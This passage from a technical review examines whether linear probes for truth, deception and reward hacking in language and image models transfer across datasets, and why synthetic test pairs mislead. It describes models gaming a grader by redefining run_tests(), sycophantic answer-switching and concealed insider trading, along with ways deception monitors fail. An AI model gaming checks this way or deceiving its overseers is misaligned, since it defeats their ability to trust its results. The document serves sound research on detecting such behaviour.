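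The ceiling also depends on the number of pairs. If the learned subspace came from 500 pairs and each half of the test source has 20, the ceiling could be too low and the share could exceed 100 per cent. The fairest comparison fits both subspaces on the same number of pairs.

Papers in other fields use similar reference points. *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), which studies compressed image features, reports captured energy as a percentage of what principal components of the same rank capture. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) measures how well subspaces from familiar and shifted data agree, and compares that agreement with two references, random subspaces and split halves of the same data. For roughly the first ten directions, the subspaces agreed nearly as well as two halves of the familiar data did. Beyond those directions, agreement fell towards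 the random level.

Energy far below the null can also be a finding. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* describes motor cortex recordings in which the main components of activity during preparation explain much less of the activity during movement than random subspaces would. The two kinds of activity therefore seem to occupy separate sets of directions. If a truth direction's energy on a new dataset were also far below the null, truth might occupy a separate set of directions there.

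### Low energy with perfect separation

The planted-signal example had an energy of 2.6 per cent and almost no misordered pairs, so a cutoff of 5 per cent would have rejected an excellent direction. Kutluozen and colleagues study the same gap in image models, and they treat it as a reason to distrust probes. They distinguish how well activations predict a property, which is what a probe measures, from how much of the activations the property predicts. The second quantity is reverse predictivity. For activations $f$ and a list of properties $z$, it is

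$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f - Wz - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2},$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ give the best linear prediction of $f$ from $z$. A value of 1 means that activations vary only with the listed properties.

Suppose that one coordinate equals the property and has a variance of 1, while 4,095 others vary independently of it, each with a variance of 0.01. A probe can read the property perfectly, but reverse predictivity is $1/(1 + 40.95)$, or 2.4 per cent, and it approaches zero as more such coordinates are added.

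Reverse predictivity is related to subspace energy. For a property with two equally common values, reverse predictivity is the share $r$ of activation variance that comes from the gap between the class averages. If positive and negative examples are paired at random, this gap accounts for $2r/(1+r)$ of the total squared length of the differences between paired activations. A reverse predictivity of 5 per cent therefore corresponds to a share of about 9.5 per cent. Well-matched pairs would give a higher share, because subtraction removes some of the other variation.

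It also has a ceiling. If the properties vary in $r$ independent ways, whatever they predict lies in at most $r$ dimensions, and no $r$ dimensions hold more variance than the first $r$ principal components. Hence

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

For a single property, the upper limit on subspace energy is the first component's share of the variance. Dividing the energy by this limit makes models with different spectra easier to compare, although the energy often cannot reach the limit.

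A related measure, spectral concentration, rescales the first $r$ principal components to equal variance, so that each counts equally, and averages the fraction of each that the properties predict. It is high when the properties account for much of the variation along the main axes of the activations.

#### The simulation

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested these measures on a case with a known answer. They drew points from a square, passed each point's two coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to small neural networks. They left some networks at their random initial weights and trained others to output the coordinates through a linear readout.

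With 1,024 features, a probe recovered the coordinates perfectly from both kinds of network. Reverse predictivity was 0.99 for networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 0.78 for networks trained without it, and about 0.2 for random networks. The first two principal components held 99.6 per cent of the variance in networks trained with weight decay and 25 per cent in random networks.

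The two trained versions output the coordinates equally well, even though their energies are 0.99 and 0.78. This is probably because reading a property from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights, so the penalty pushes the property into directions with more variance. The energy of a learned direction can therefore depend on how the network was trained, without affecting how well a probe reads the property. Spectral concentration was less useful here because, at this width, it was 0.71 even for random networks.

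#### The image models

The main experiments used DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, and compared it with copies that had random weights. SVG-World is a set of drawn scenes made for the study, and its properties are the positions of four people and two animals. CelebA contains photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. The other three datasets show simple objects. Each cell gives the value for the pretrained model first and the random one second.

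| Dataset | Probe $R^2$ | Reverse predictivity | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

On SVG-World, training raised the probe's score by a factor of 1.4 and reverse predictivity by a factor of about 8. Spectral concentration rose from 0.03 to 0.26. Five other transformer models also had higher reverse predictivity than their random copies. But within the DINOv3 family, the largest model decoded positions better than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) and had lower reverse predictivity (0.17 against 0.26). When a model represents many things, each accounts for less of the variance, so low energy doesn't mean that a representation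 is weak.

The results on dSprites and 3D Shapes show that the opposite mistake is possible. Untrained networks had high reverse predictivity there because their activations varied mostly in a few directions, with participation ratios of 1.9 and 3.8. On 3D Shapes even the raw pixels scored 0.84, because an object's size and colour determine most of a simple picture. On MPI3D the random network scores higher than the pretrained model on the raw measure, but accounting for the ceiling reverses the ranking, because the random network's ceiling is 0.96 and the pretrained model's is 0.35.

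How the properties are encoded as numbers also affects the result. On 3D Shapes, changing only the encoding moved the pretrained model from 0.56 behind to 0.08 ahead.

Kutluozen and colleagues also fitted probes on one drawing style of SVG-World and tested them on another. Predicted and true positions had an average correlation of 0.46 for the pretrained model and 0.10 for the random one. Without rescaling, the pretrained model's $R^2$ across styles was −58.8. The directions partly transferred but the scale of the scores didn't, much as a ranking can still hold when a cutoff fails.

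They expect directions that account for a small share of the variance to work on familiar data but degrade when the data shifts or when the directions are used to intervene on the model. This is plausible, because the rest of the activation could change in ways that were absent from the probe's training data. But they didn't test the prediction, and all their models process images. They also acknowledge that the measures understate the importance of properties that are rare or lie in directions with little variance. Deception may well be such a property. Low energy is therefore a reason to run more transfer tests, but a direction that passes them shouldn't be discarded for low energy alone.

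### High energy without relevance

A subspace can also hold a lot of energy and be irrelevant to the behaviour of interest. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found this in *Context or Knowledge*, which studies how language models report the source of an answer. In their task, a model reads a short document, answers a factual question, and then reports whether the answer came from the document or its own knowledge.

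A model stores two vectors per token at each layer, a key and a value, and uses them when it processes later tokens. Afendulev and colleagues paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents, so that the model reported the document as its source in one run and its own knowledge in the other. They then copied the stored vectors for the question and answer from one run (the donor) to the other (the recipient). The model's report in the recipient run always switched to the one from the donor run, whichever source that was.

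They then copied only the components along directions fitted on other kinds of facts. This switched 97.9 per cent of reports in OLMo 3 7B and 100 per cent in Qwen3 8B. The fitted directions contained 12 to 36 per cent of the energy in the held-out differences between donor and recipient, while random directions contained at most 0.8 per cent. The fitted directions could therefore have worked simply because copying along them changed the activations more.

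To test this, they built an energy-matched control. They removed the fitted direction from the differences, then took the leading principal components of the remainder until these held at least as much energy on the fitting data as the fitted direction did. This usually required several components, and sometimes more than a hundred, whereas each group of vectors had only one fitted direction.

| | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
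|---|---|---|
| Energy in held-out values, fitted / control | 11.6% / 12.3% | 15.7% / 18.5% |
| Energy in held-out keys, fitted / control | 25.1% / 21.0% | 36.2% / 49.3% |
| Reports switched by copying only these components | 97.9% / 0% | 100% / 2.6% |
| Reports switched by copying everything except these components | 1.1% / 100% | 0% / 94.7% |

In Qwen, the control held more energy than the fitted directions in both keys and values but still switched almost no reports. Energy alone therefore can't identify the directions that matter. In OLMo, the control held somewhat less energy in the keys, but a four-point gap is unlikely to explain a difference between 97.9 and 0 per cent. The experiment covers one narrow task in two fairly small models, and the control's components may well matter for behaviour other than the source report.

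A control matched only in rank would have been much weaker. Nadaf removed a persona subspace from a model's activations and found that removing a random subspace of the same rank had 0.7 per cent of the effect. But a random subspace holds only about $k/d$ of the activation, so removing any subspace that holds a much larger share might have had the same effect as removing the persona subspace. Nadaf acknowledges this and adds that the control was a single random draw, reused across three training runs, so it gives no null distribution.

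## Comparing directions fitted on different datasets

Held-out scores and subspace energy both test one learned direction or subspace on new examples. A tester can also fit a separate direction on each dataset and compare the directions. If truth directions fitted on geography and on chemistry are nearly parallel, each should work on the other's examples. It is much less certain that directions that work on each other's examples are nearly parallel, because two directions can be far from parallel and still rank the same examples in nearly the same order.

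### Split-half agreement

Two directions fitted on different samples of the same data won't match exactly. In the planted-signal example, a direction fitted on 20 pairs is about half signal and half noise by squared length. A second direction, fitted on 20 other pairs, contains the same signal but different noise, so the cosine between the two is about $0.05/0.0975 = 0.51$. A cosine this far below 1 therefore doesn't show that the two samples contrast different properties.

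To find out how high the cosine could be, the tester splits each dataset in half, as for the ceiling on subspace energy, and takes the cosine between the directions fitted on the two halves. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares a direction for the cost of false negatives with one for the cost of false positives. It first splits the training patients in half and uses the agreement between halves within each kind of cost as the ceiling for the agreement between the two kinds.

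A half-sample direction is noisier than one fitted on the whole dataset, so the split-half cosine $r$ understates the ceiling for full-sample directions. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

In the planted example, the directions fitted on two halves of 10 pairs each have a cosine of about 0.345. The formula converts this to 0.51, the correct value for two sets of 20. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) applies the formula to recordings of brain responses, averages over many random splits, and takes the square root. For directions, the square root estimates the cosine between the fitted direction and the true one. In this example the estimate is 0.72, an angle of 44 degrees.

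The same reasoning gives a rough correction for two datasets $A$ and $B$. If the noise in the two fits is independent, the observed cosine is the true cosine multiplied by $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the full-sample values. With $r_A = 0.51$, $r_B = 0.90$ and an observed cosine of 0.40, the estimated true cosine is $0.40/0.68 = 0.59$. An estimate well above 1 usually means that the two datasets share something, such as a template, that the halves of each dataset don't share.

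*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows how much the ceiling can change the interpretation. The study fitted emotion directions in a speech model separately on two halves of a set of ten speakers, then compared them across the halves. Anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, while anger had a cosine of only 0.65 with itself. A different emotion was therefore almost as close as the same emotion in other voices, although the 0.60 alone might have suggested related but distinct directions. Sadness was much more distinct: its cosine with its nearest neighbour was 0.58 lower than its cosine with itself. When all the directions came from the same ten speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions was due to the shared voices. The halves should therefore come from different sources, not just contain different pairs.

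The datasets also need to be separate, because shared examples raise the cosine between the directions. Braun compared 100-pair directions with a 500-pair reference that included the same pairs, so their cosine would have been about 0.45 even if the pairs were pure noise. Allowing for this overlap, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to about 0.76 between directions fitted on two separate sets of 100 pairs.

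### Cosine and Mahalanobis cosine

The ordinary cosine between two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A \rVert \, \lVert w_B \rVert}.$$

It gives every coordinate the same importance, although a weight on a coordinate that barely varies has almost no effect on the scores. The Mahalanobis cosine takes this into account by including the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

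$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The two probes give an activation $h$ the scores $w_A \cdot h$ and $w_B \cdot h$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, the scores have covariance $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$ and variances $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A$ and $w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the probes' scores on the test data, $\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$.

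Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and the probes have weights $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$. Then

$$\cos = \frac{1 - 25}{26} = -0.92, \qquad \cos_\Sigma = \frac{100 - 25}{100 + 25} = 0.60.$$

The probes are nearly opposite by plain cosine, but their scores are clearly positively correlated, because both probes give the same weight to the first coordinate, whose standard deviation is ten times that of the second. This correlation depends on the test data as well as on the probes. If the first coordinate had variance 1 and the second had variance 100, the same two probes would have a Mahalanobis cosine of −0.999.

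*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares the Mahalanobis cosine with the plain cosine on truth and honesty probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Each data point is a pair of datasets, one for fitting the probe and one for testing it. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two datasets' probes predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, against 0.56 for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, whether or not the probe transferred well. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but effectively varied along fewer than 200 directions, so most of each weight vector had little influence on the scores. In simulations with five kinds of data, the $R^2$ was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the plain cosine.

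An $R^2$ of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks. Suppose that $w_B$ is the best linear classifier for the test data in Fisher's sense, $w_B = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the test set's class averages. Then $\Sigma$ cancels, and $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B = w_A \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, which is the gap between the two classes' average scores on probe $A$. The whole expression becomes

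$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{\text{gap on probe } A, \text{ in standard deviations}}{\text{gap on probe } B, \text{ in standard deviations}}.$$

The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the transferred probe's separation as a fraction of the best achievable separation, and AUROC also rises with the transferred probe's separation. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that the relationship between the Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC is close to linear under suitable conditions. According to the paper, linearity should fail when the classes are unbalanced, when the second probe is a difference-of-means direction, or when $\Sigma$ is the pooled within-class covariance instead of the total covariance. Logistic regression is a reasonable choice for the second probe, since Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds the Fisher direction when data is unlimited and the classes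 have the same covariance.

A high Mahalanobis cosine can mislead if probe $B$ classifies the test data poorly. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the second coordinate is the property, $+1$ or $-1$, and the first is unrelated, normally distributed variation. The probe $(1, 5)$ then has an AUROC of 0.76, and $(1, -5)$ has an AUROC of 0.24. Their scores correlate at 0.60 only because both include the same unrelated variation.

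The Mahalanobis cosine also can't replace a transfer test. Fitting probe $B$ requires labelled examples from the test source, and the tester can use those to compute the AUROC of probe $A$ directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is mainly useful for explaining a result, for instance by showing that two probes with a plain cosine near zero produce almost the same scores.

### How alignment affects transfer

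The proposition in *How are linear representations learned?* relates a probe's transfer between two contexts to the angle between the class differences in those contexts. For example, the classes could be squares and circles, and the contexts could be red and blue. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation for red squares minus that for red circles, let $u_{\text{blue}}$ be the same difference for blue shapes, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The probe is $u_{\text{red}}$ scaled to length one.

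When this probe scores the blue examples, the averages of the two classes are $\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert \alpha$ apart. A cutoff midway between them is half that distance from each. If the scores within each class are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of blue examples on the wrong side is

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right).$$

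The table gives the error for two values of $\lVert u_{\text{blue}} \rVert/\sigma$, the distance between the blue classes relative to the spread of their scores.

| Alignment $\alpha$ | Error when the distance is 4 | Error when the distance is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 34% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 100% |

A cosine of 0.2 can accompany either poor or excellent transfer, so there is no general cutoff below which a direction fails. The sign matters more, because at a cosine of exactly zero the probe performs at chance however far apart the classes are, and a negative cosine reverses its ranking of examples.

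The formula places the cutoff at the midpoint of the blue classes, which can't be found from red examples alone. It therefore predicts how well the ranking transfers, or how well a monitor fitted only on red examples works after someone resets its cutoff. The formula also treats the class averages as known, but with few examples, noise lowers the measured $\alpha$, and the split-half ceiling applies here too.

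The study also changed the alignment and tested whether probe transfer changed too. The test used Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, and 18 concepts, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". Replacing the nonlinear function in the block just before the measured activations with the identity function raised the alignment for all 18 concepts. Probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

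### One truth direction or several

Much of the work on comparing directions concerns truth. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on one set of simple statements and tested them on others, in three Llama 2 models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes fitted on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers correctly classified over 95 per cent of statements about Spanish vocabulary, with every fitting method they tried. The two topics have almost nothing in common, so this was good early evidence for a truth direction that isn't tied to one subject.

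Negation was harder. In the early layers of the 13B model, statements about cities and their negations separated into true and false along opposite directions. The directions were perpendicular in later layers and aligned in layers later still. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain both truth and a second feature, such as the close association between Beijing and China. "Beijing is in China" is true and "Beijing is not in China" is false, but both mention the same closely associated pair. If truth moves activations by $t$ and association moves them by a perpendicular vector $a$, the fitted direction is $t + a$ for the plain statements and $t - a$ for the negated ones. Their cosine is

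$$\frac{\lVert t \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2}{\lVert t \rVert^2 + \lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

This is negative when association is stronger, zero when the two are equal and positive when truth is stronger, which would account for all three patterns. When $t$ and $a$ are equally long, the two fitted directions are perpendicular even though $t$ separates true from false in both sets. Fitting on both sets together cancels $a$. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the negated city statements improved generalisation, mostly on negated statements about Spanish words.

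Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the negation test on eight Llama models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They fitted probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B, and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that a consistent truth direction appears only in more capable models, and that the failures earlier researchers blamed on probes come from the models.

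The trend agrees with what Marks and Tegmark saw, but the criterion is lenient, because any AUROC above 0.5 counts as success, whether it is 0.55 or 0.99. Reusing the same facts makes the negation test harder, since a probe that had learned to score "Paris" with "France" as true would also score "Paris is not in France" as true. The same reuse makes the task easier in the test on statements joined by "and" or "or". All the probes passed this test in Llama 3.1 8B, and on three topics they did better on "and" than on "or".

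Bao and colleagues also applied probes fitted on simple statements to questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, these probes had higher AUROCs than probes fitted on MMLU itself. The researchers then used one probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. The filter kept 80 per cent of the answers and raised the share of correct ones from 55 to 64 per cent. It therefore removed about 35 per cent of the wrong answers and 7 per cent of the right ones, so the direction transferred, but the filter missed most errors.

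Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, and fitted a logistic regression probe on each to predict whether the model's answer was correct. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes transferred among general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the pair fitted on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both general-knowledge datasets, had one above 0.7. Cosine similarity correlated with transfer performance (r = 0.59).

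"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these cosines. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen's activations, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so a value of 0.4 would indicate substantial shared structure. The study doesn't report split-half agreement, which would show how much of the difference between probes is noise. It also uses the plain cosine, and its correlation of 0.59 means an $R^2$ of only 0.35. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* attributes this weak relationship to the choice of measure.

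Sparse probes, which are fitted so that most of their weights are zero, provide further evidence. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared fewer than 15 per cent of the coordinates they used. This is weaker evidence than the cosines because a sparse probe may use any one of several coordinates that carry similar information, so even two probes fitted on halves of one dataset might share few coordinates.

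The poor transfer doesn't depend on the choice of similarity measure. When Azizian and colleagues fitted a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, performance fell substantially for every held-out task. A more complex probe, with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing among them, did no better. Even a probe refitted on the target task did worse than an unrestricted one when it could use only combinations of the other six tasks' directions.

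Part of the disagreement may arise because the probes detect different things. Bao and colleagues fitted probes on statements whose truth doesn't depend on who makes them, whereas Azizian and colleagues labelled whether a model had answered correctly. A model that gets a sum wrong may have no internal sign of the error, or one that reflects the difficulty of the question. Probes for such signs could differ between tasks even if the model represented the truth of simple statements along a single direction.

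### Joint training across domains

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that general and domain-specific truth directions exist side by side, which could reconcile these findings. Its five main datasets contain statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Two more datasets cover different kinds of lying. In the sycophancy set, a model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Each example has a control with the same user and question, in which the user prefers the model's original answer. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the instruction and counts as the lie.

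Probes fitted on any of the five main datasets transferred well to the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe fitted on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the main datasets. But a single probe fitted on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. The study concludes that a general direction exists and that fitting a probe on one domain does not find it.

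The study also fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another on what remained. After removing the directions that worked across domains, it found others that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the rest. A probe fitted on a single dataset probably mixes both kinds of direction.

Poor transfer between two datasets therefore shows only that the direction fitted on one is unsuitable for the other. The second dataset's activations may still contain the property, and a single direction may still work on both. The $t + a$ and $t - a$ example illustrates this, since the two directions are perpendicular but share the component $t$.

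But a joint probe can succeed even when the domains have no truth direction in common. Suppose seven domains have perpendicular truth directions of equal strength. The sum of these directions has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{7} = 0.38$ with each of them. If the two classes in each domain are 4 standard deviations apart, the summed direction has an AUROC of 0.86 in all seven, compared with 0.998 for each domain's own direction. A sum of only six directions would be perpendicular to the seventh and have an AUROC of 0.5 in that domain. Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained one probe on all seven tasks. It worked about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than a probe for each task. Leaving a task out of training caused a large drop.

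Reversing the labels in a random half of the domains and refitting the joint probe can help distinguish a shared property from a sum of unrelated ones. If the domains' directions are perpendicular, the new probe would do just as well, because each direction has the same absolute cosine with the sum whether it is added or subtracted. If the domains share a direction, the reversed domains would counteract the others and the scores would fall.

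The expectation-inverted set already resembles such a reversal. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 there, because true statements count as lies. The joint probe performed well on both this set and the ordinary statements, so it can't be tracking literal truth alone. It could be tracking a more abstract kind of honesty, or it could be several directions added together. The second possibility is the study's suggested explanation for why steering with its general direction was slightly harmful, while steering with most domain-specific directions helped.

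The fitting method also affects how much transfer appears. With stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights more heavily, probes fitted on four of the main datasets had an AUROC on sycophancy of 0.62 in the chat version of Llama 70B and 0.74 in the base version, which had no assistant training. The study presents the gap as evidence that assistant training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood. But in the Qwen models, the corresponding loss of alignment appeared only with the stronger regularisation. A tester who finds poor transfer should therefore vary the regularisation before concluding that two domains use different directions.

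The strongest evidence for a general direction would be a joint probe that works on a domain left out of its training. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* recommends training lie detectors on the most varied data available, but warns that they may still miss new kinds of deception.

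## Why synthetic test pairs mislead

Writing examples is the easiest way to get varied data. Real examples of deception or reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded) are rare, so testers often rely on synthetic pairs, which a person or a model writes for the test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but insufficient on their own.

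Synthetic pairs can produce false passes and false failures. If the pairs also differ in something other than the property, a direction can pass by tracking that difference instead. If the pairs never put the model in the state of interest, a direction that does track the property can fail because there is nothing to detect. Neither error is inevitable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fitted their probes on constructed pairs, and the probes still detected concealed insider trading.

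### How a direction can pass without tracking the property

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to write 50 honest and 50 deceptive replies to customers. The deceptive replies may be longer and contain more reassurances. The tester can check for this by trying to predict the labels from length alone, and then from the words alone. It is harder to rule out that the direction tracks the instruction to deceive, just as Nyoma's probes may have tracked the roleplay template. When a model is told to lie, some deception probes give its reply the same score whether or not it actually lies.

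Authorship is probably the easiest difference to miss, because a person comparing the texts might notice nothing unusual. Text that a model generated consists mostly of tokens to which it assigned high probability, while text from elsewhere contains more low-probability tokens, and this affects the activations. If the cheating examples come from another author and the honest ones from the tested model, the direction may only separate the two authors' texts.

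### A vampire placebo

In 2026, an independent researcher in Perth who posts on LessWrong as wassname ran into this problem while trying to stop a model from learning to cheat. During training, each sample produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust the model's weights. The experiment used gradient routing, which lets the gradients from chosen samples adjust only one part of the network.

This experiment trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to Qwen3 4B. If cheating solutions update only one adapter, the model should learn to cheat mainly in that adapter, and deleting it before deployment should remove the cheating. The method normally needs labels for the unwanted samples, though it still works when 40 to 50 per cent of the labels are missing. To avoid needing any labels, wassname used a direction to choose the samples. This direction was the average difference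 in activations between the cheating and clean solutions in about 20 synthetic pairs.

The model had to solve programming problems. It could cheat by defining a function called run_tests() in its answer, which replaced the grader's function of the same name. To save computing time, wassname added about four ready-made cheating solutions, but no ready-made clean ones, to the 28 or so solutions that the model wrote at each of the first 30 training steps. As a result, most of the cheating solutions came from another author, while the clean ones came from the model.

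The table shows how often the model cheated on held-out problems after the quarantined adapter was gone.

| Direction used to choose samples | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Cheating against clean solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires against werewolves | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.094 |
| No routing | 0.323 |

A direction fitted on pairs about vampires and werewolves removed cheating as completely as the real one. According to wassname, this happened because the ready-made solutions were so easy to tell from the model's own that almost any meaningful direction could remove cheating. The real direction's score of 0.000 is therefore not evidence that it tracks cheating.

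Without the placebo, the result would have looked convincing, because the real direction also beat a random one. That comparison wasn't fair, since the random direction, unlike the real one and the placebo, lay outside the subspace that the adapters used. It was also imprecise because each evaluation used 32 prompts, so a score of 0.094 could mean just three cheating answers. If training needs ready-made cheating solutions, wassname suggests adding the same number of clean ones from the same source.

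### The same kind of pairs on real rollouts

For the next test, wassname ran training without the ready-made solutions and saved the first checkpoint at which the model had produced both a cheating and a correct solution. All the rollouts (complete attempts at a problem) were now on-policy. The task was to pick out the ones in which the model cheated.

One direction came from synthetic coding pairs written by hand, and another from synthetic coding pairs the model wrote by giving a cheating and a clean answer to each prompt. A further direction, fitted on the true labels of real rollouts, showed how well a direction of this kind could do. The score is F-beta with $\beta = 0.5$, which gives precision more weight than recall. This choice reflects wassname's untested view that routing a clean solution into quarantine does more harm than missing a cheating one.

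| Where the direction was measured | Vampire placebo | Hand-written pairs | Self-generated pairs | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream (the layer's activations) | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

A precision of 35 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent would give a score of 0.37. About two out of three flagged solutions would then be clean, which makes the direction useless for routing. The direction may even be no better than flagging everything. Flagging every rollout has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of rollouts that cheat, so it would also score 0.37 if 32 per cent cheated. The write-up doesn't give that share, so the placebo is the more useful baseline. The hand-written pairs beat the placebo by 0.11 in the residual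 stream but did much worse than the placebo in the weight gradients.

The self-generated pairs did better than the hand-written ones in three of the four places, as expected if authorship matters. The hand-written pairs did better in the residual stream, however, and the evidence comes from one checkpoint.

The true-label scores of 0.69 and 0.57 may be inflated. According to wassname, all directions were scored on held-out rollouts, but these may have been held out only from the synthetic pairs, not from the data used to fit the true-label direction. If that direction was fitted on rollouts it later classified, both scores are too high, and the real gap between synthetic and real fitting data is smaller. Its low score at the adapter output, where self-generated pairs did better, makes heavy inflation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

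The hand-written pairs also had an advantage, because wassname tried many kinds and kept the best, so their failure is more credible. Full training runs confirmed that the directions from these pairs were too imprecise for routing. But the experiment covers one small model, one loophole and few runs, so it can't show that synthetic pairs generally fail to find reward hacking.

The pairs were somewhat more useful for setting the adapters' starting weights. When one adapter started in the direction of cheating and the other in the opposite direction, the trained model cheated 52.9 per cent of the time, and deleting the first adapter lowered this to 19.5 per cent. With the signs reversed, the model cheated 22 per cent of the time after the deletion. The two rates after deletion are close for runs this small, so the direction's sign may have mattered little.

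### A two-by-two test

A low score on real examples could mean, among other things, that the synthetic pairs don't contain the property, or that they contain it together with something stronger. A tester with some labelled real examples can find out which applies by fitting one direction on synthetic pairs and another on real examples, then testing each on held-out examples of both kinds.

Suppose the property moves activations along the horizontal axis and an instruction to role-play moves them along the vertical axis. Real positive examples average $(1,0)$ and real negative ones $(-1,0)$, with a standard deviation of 0.5 horizontally and 2 vertically. A tester might have any of three sets of synthetic pairs, all with a standard deviation of 0.5 along both axes:

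- In the clean set, the positives average $(1,0)$ and the negatives $(-1,0)$.
- In the mixed set, they average $(1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$, because every positive example also has the role-play instruction.
- In the empty set, they average $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$, because the instruction never produced the behaviour.

The table gives the AUROC of difference-of-means directions, assuming normal distributions.

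| Synthetic pairs | Synthetic to synthetic | Synthetic to real | Real to synthetic | Real to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Empty | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Testing only on synthetic pairs can't distinguish the three sets. Testing the synthetic direction on real examples exposes the mixed and empty sets, but their scores of 0.59 and 0.50 would be hard to tell apart with a few dozen examples. Testing the real direction on synthetic pairs separates those two sets clearly.

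The most informative pattern is in the last row, where the real direction works on new real examples but fails on the synthetic pairs. This means the real examples contain a signal that the synthetic pairs lack, so writing more pairs of the same kind or improving the fitting method won't help. A tester who had only the synthetic pairs would have wrongly rejected the real direction.

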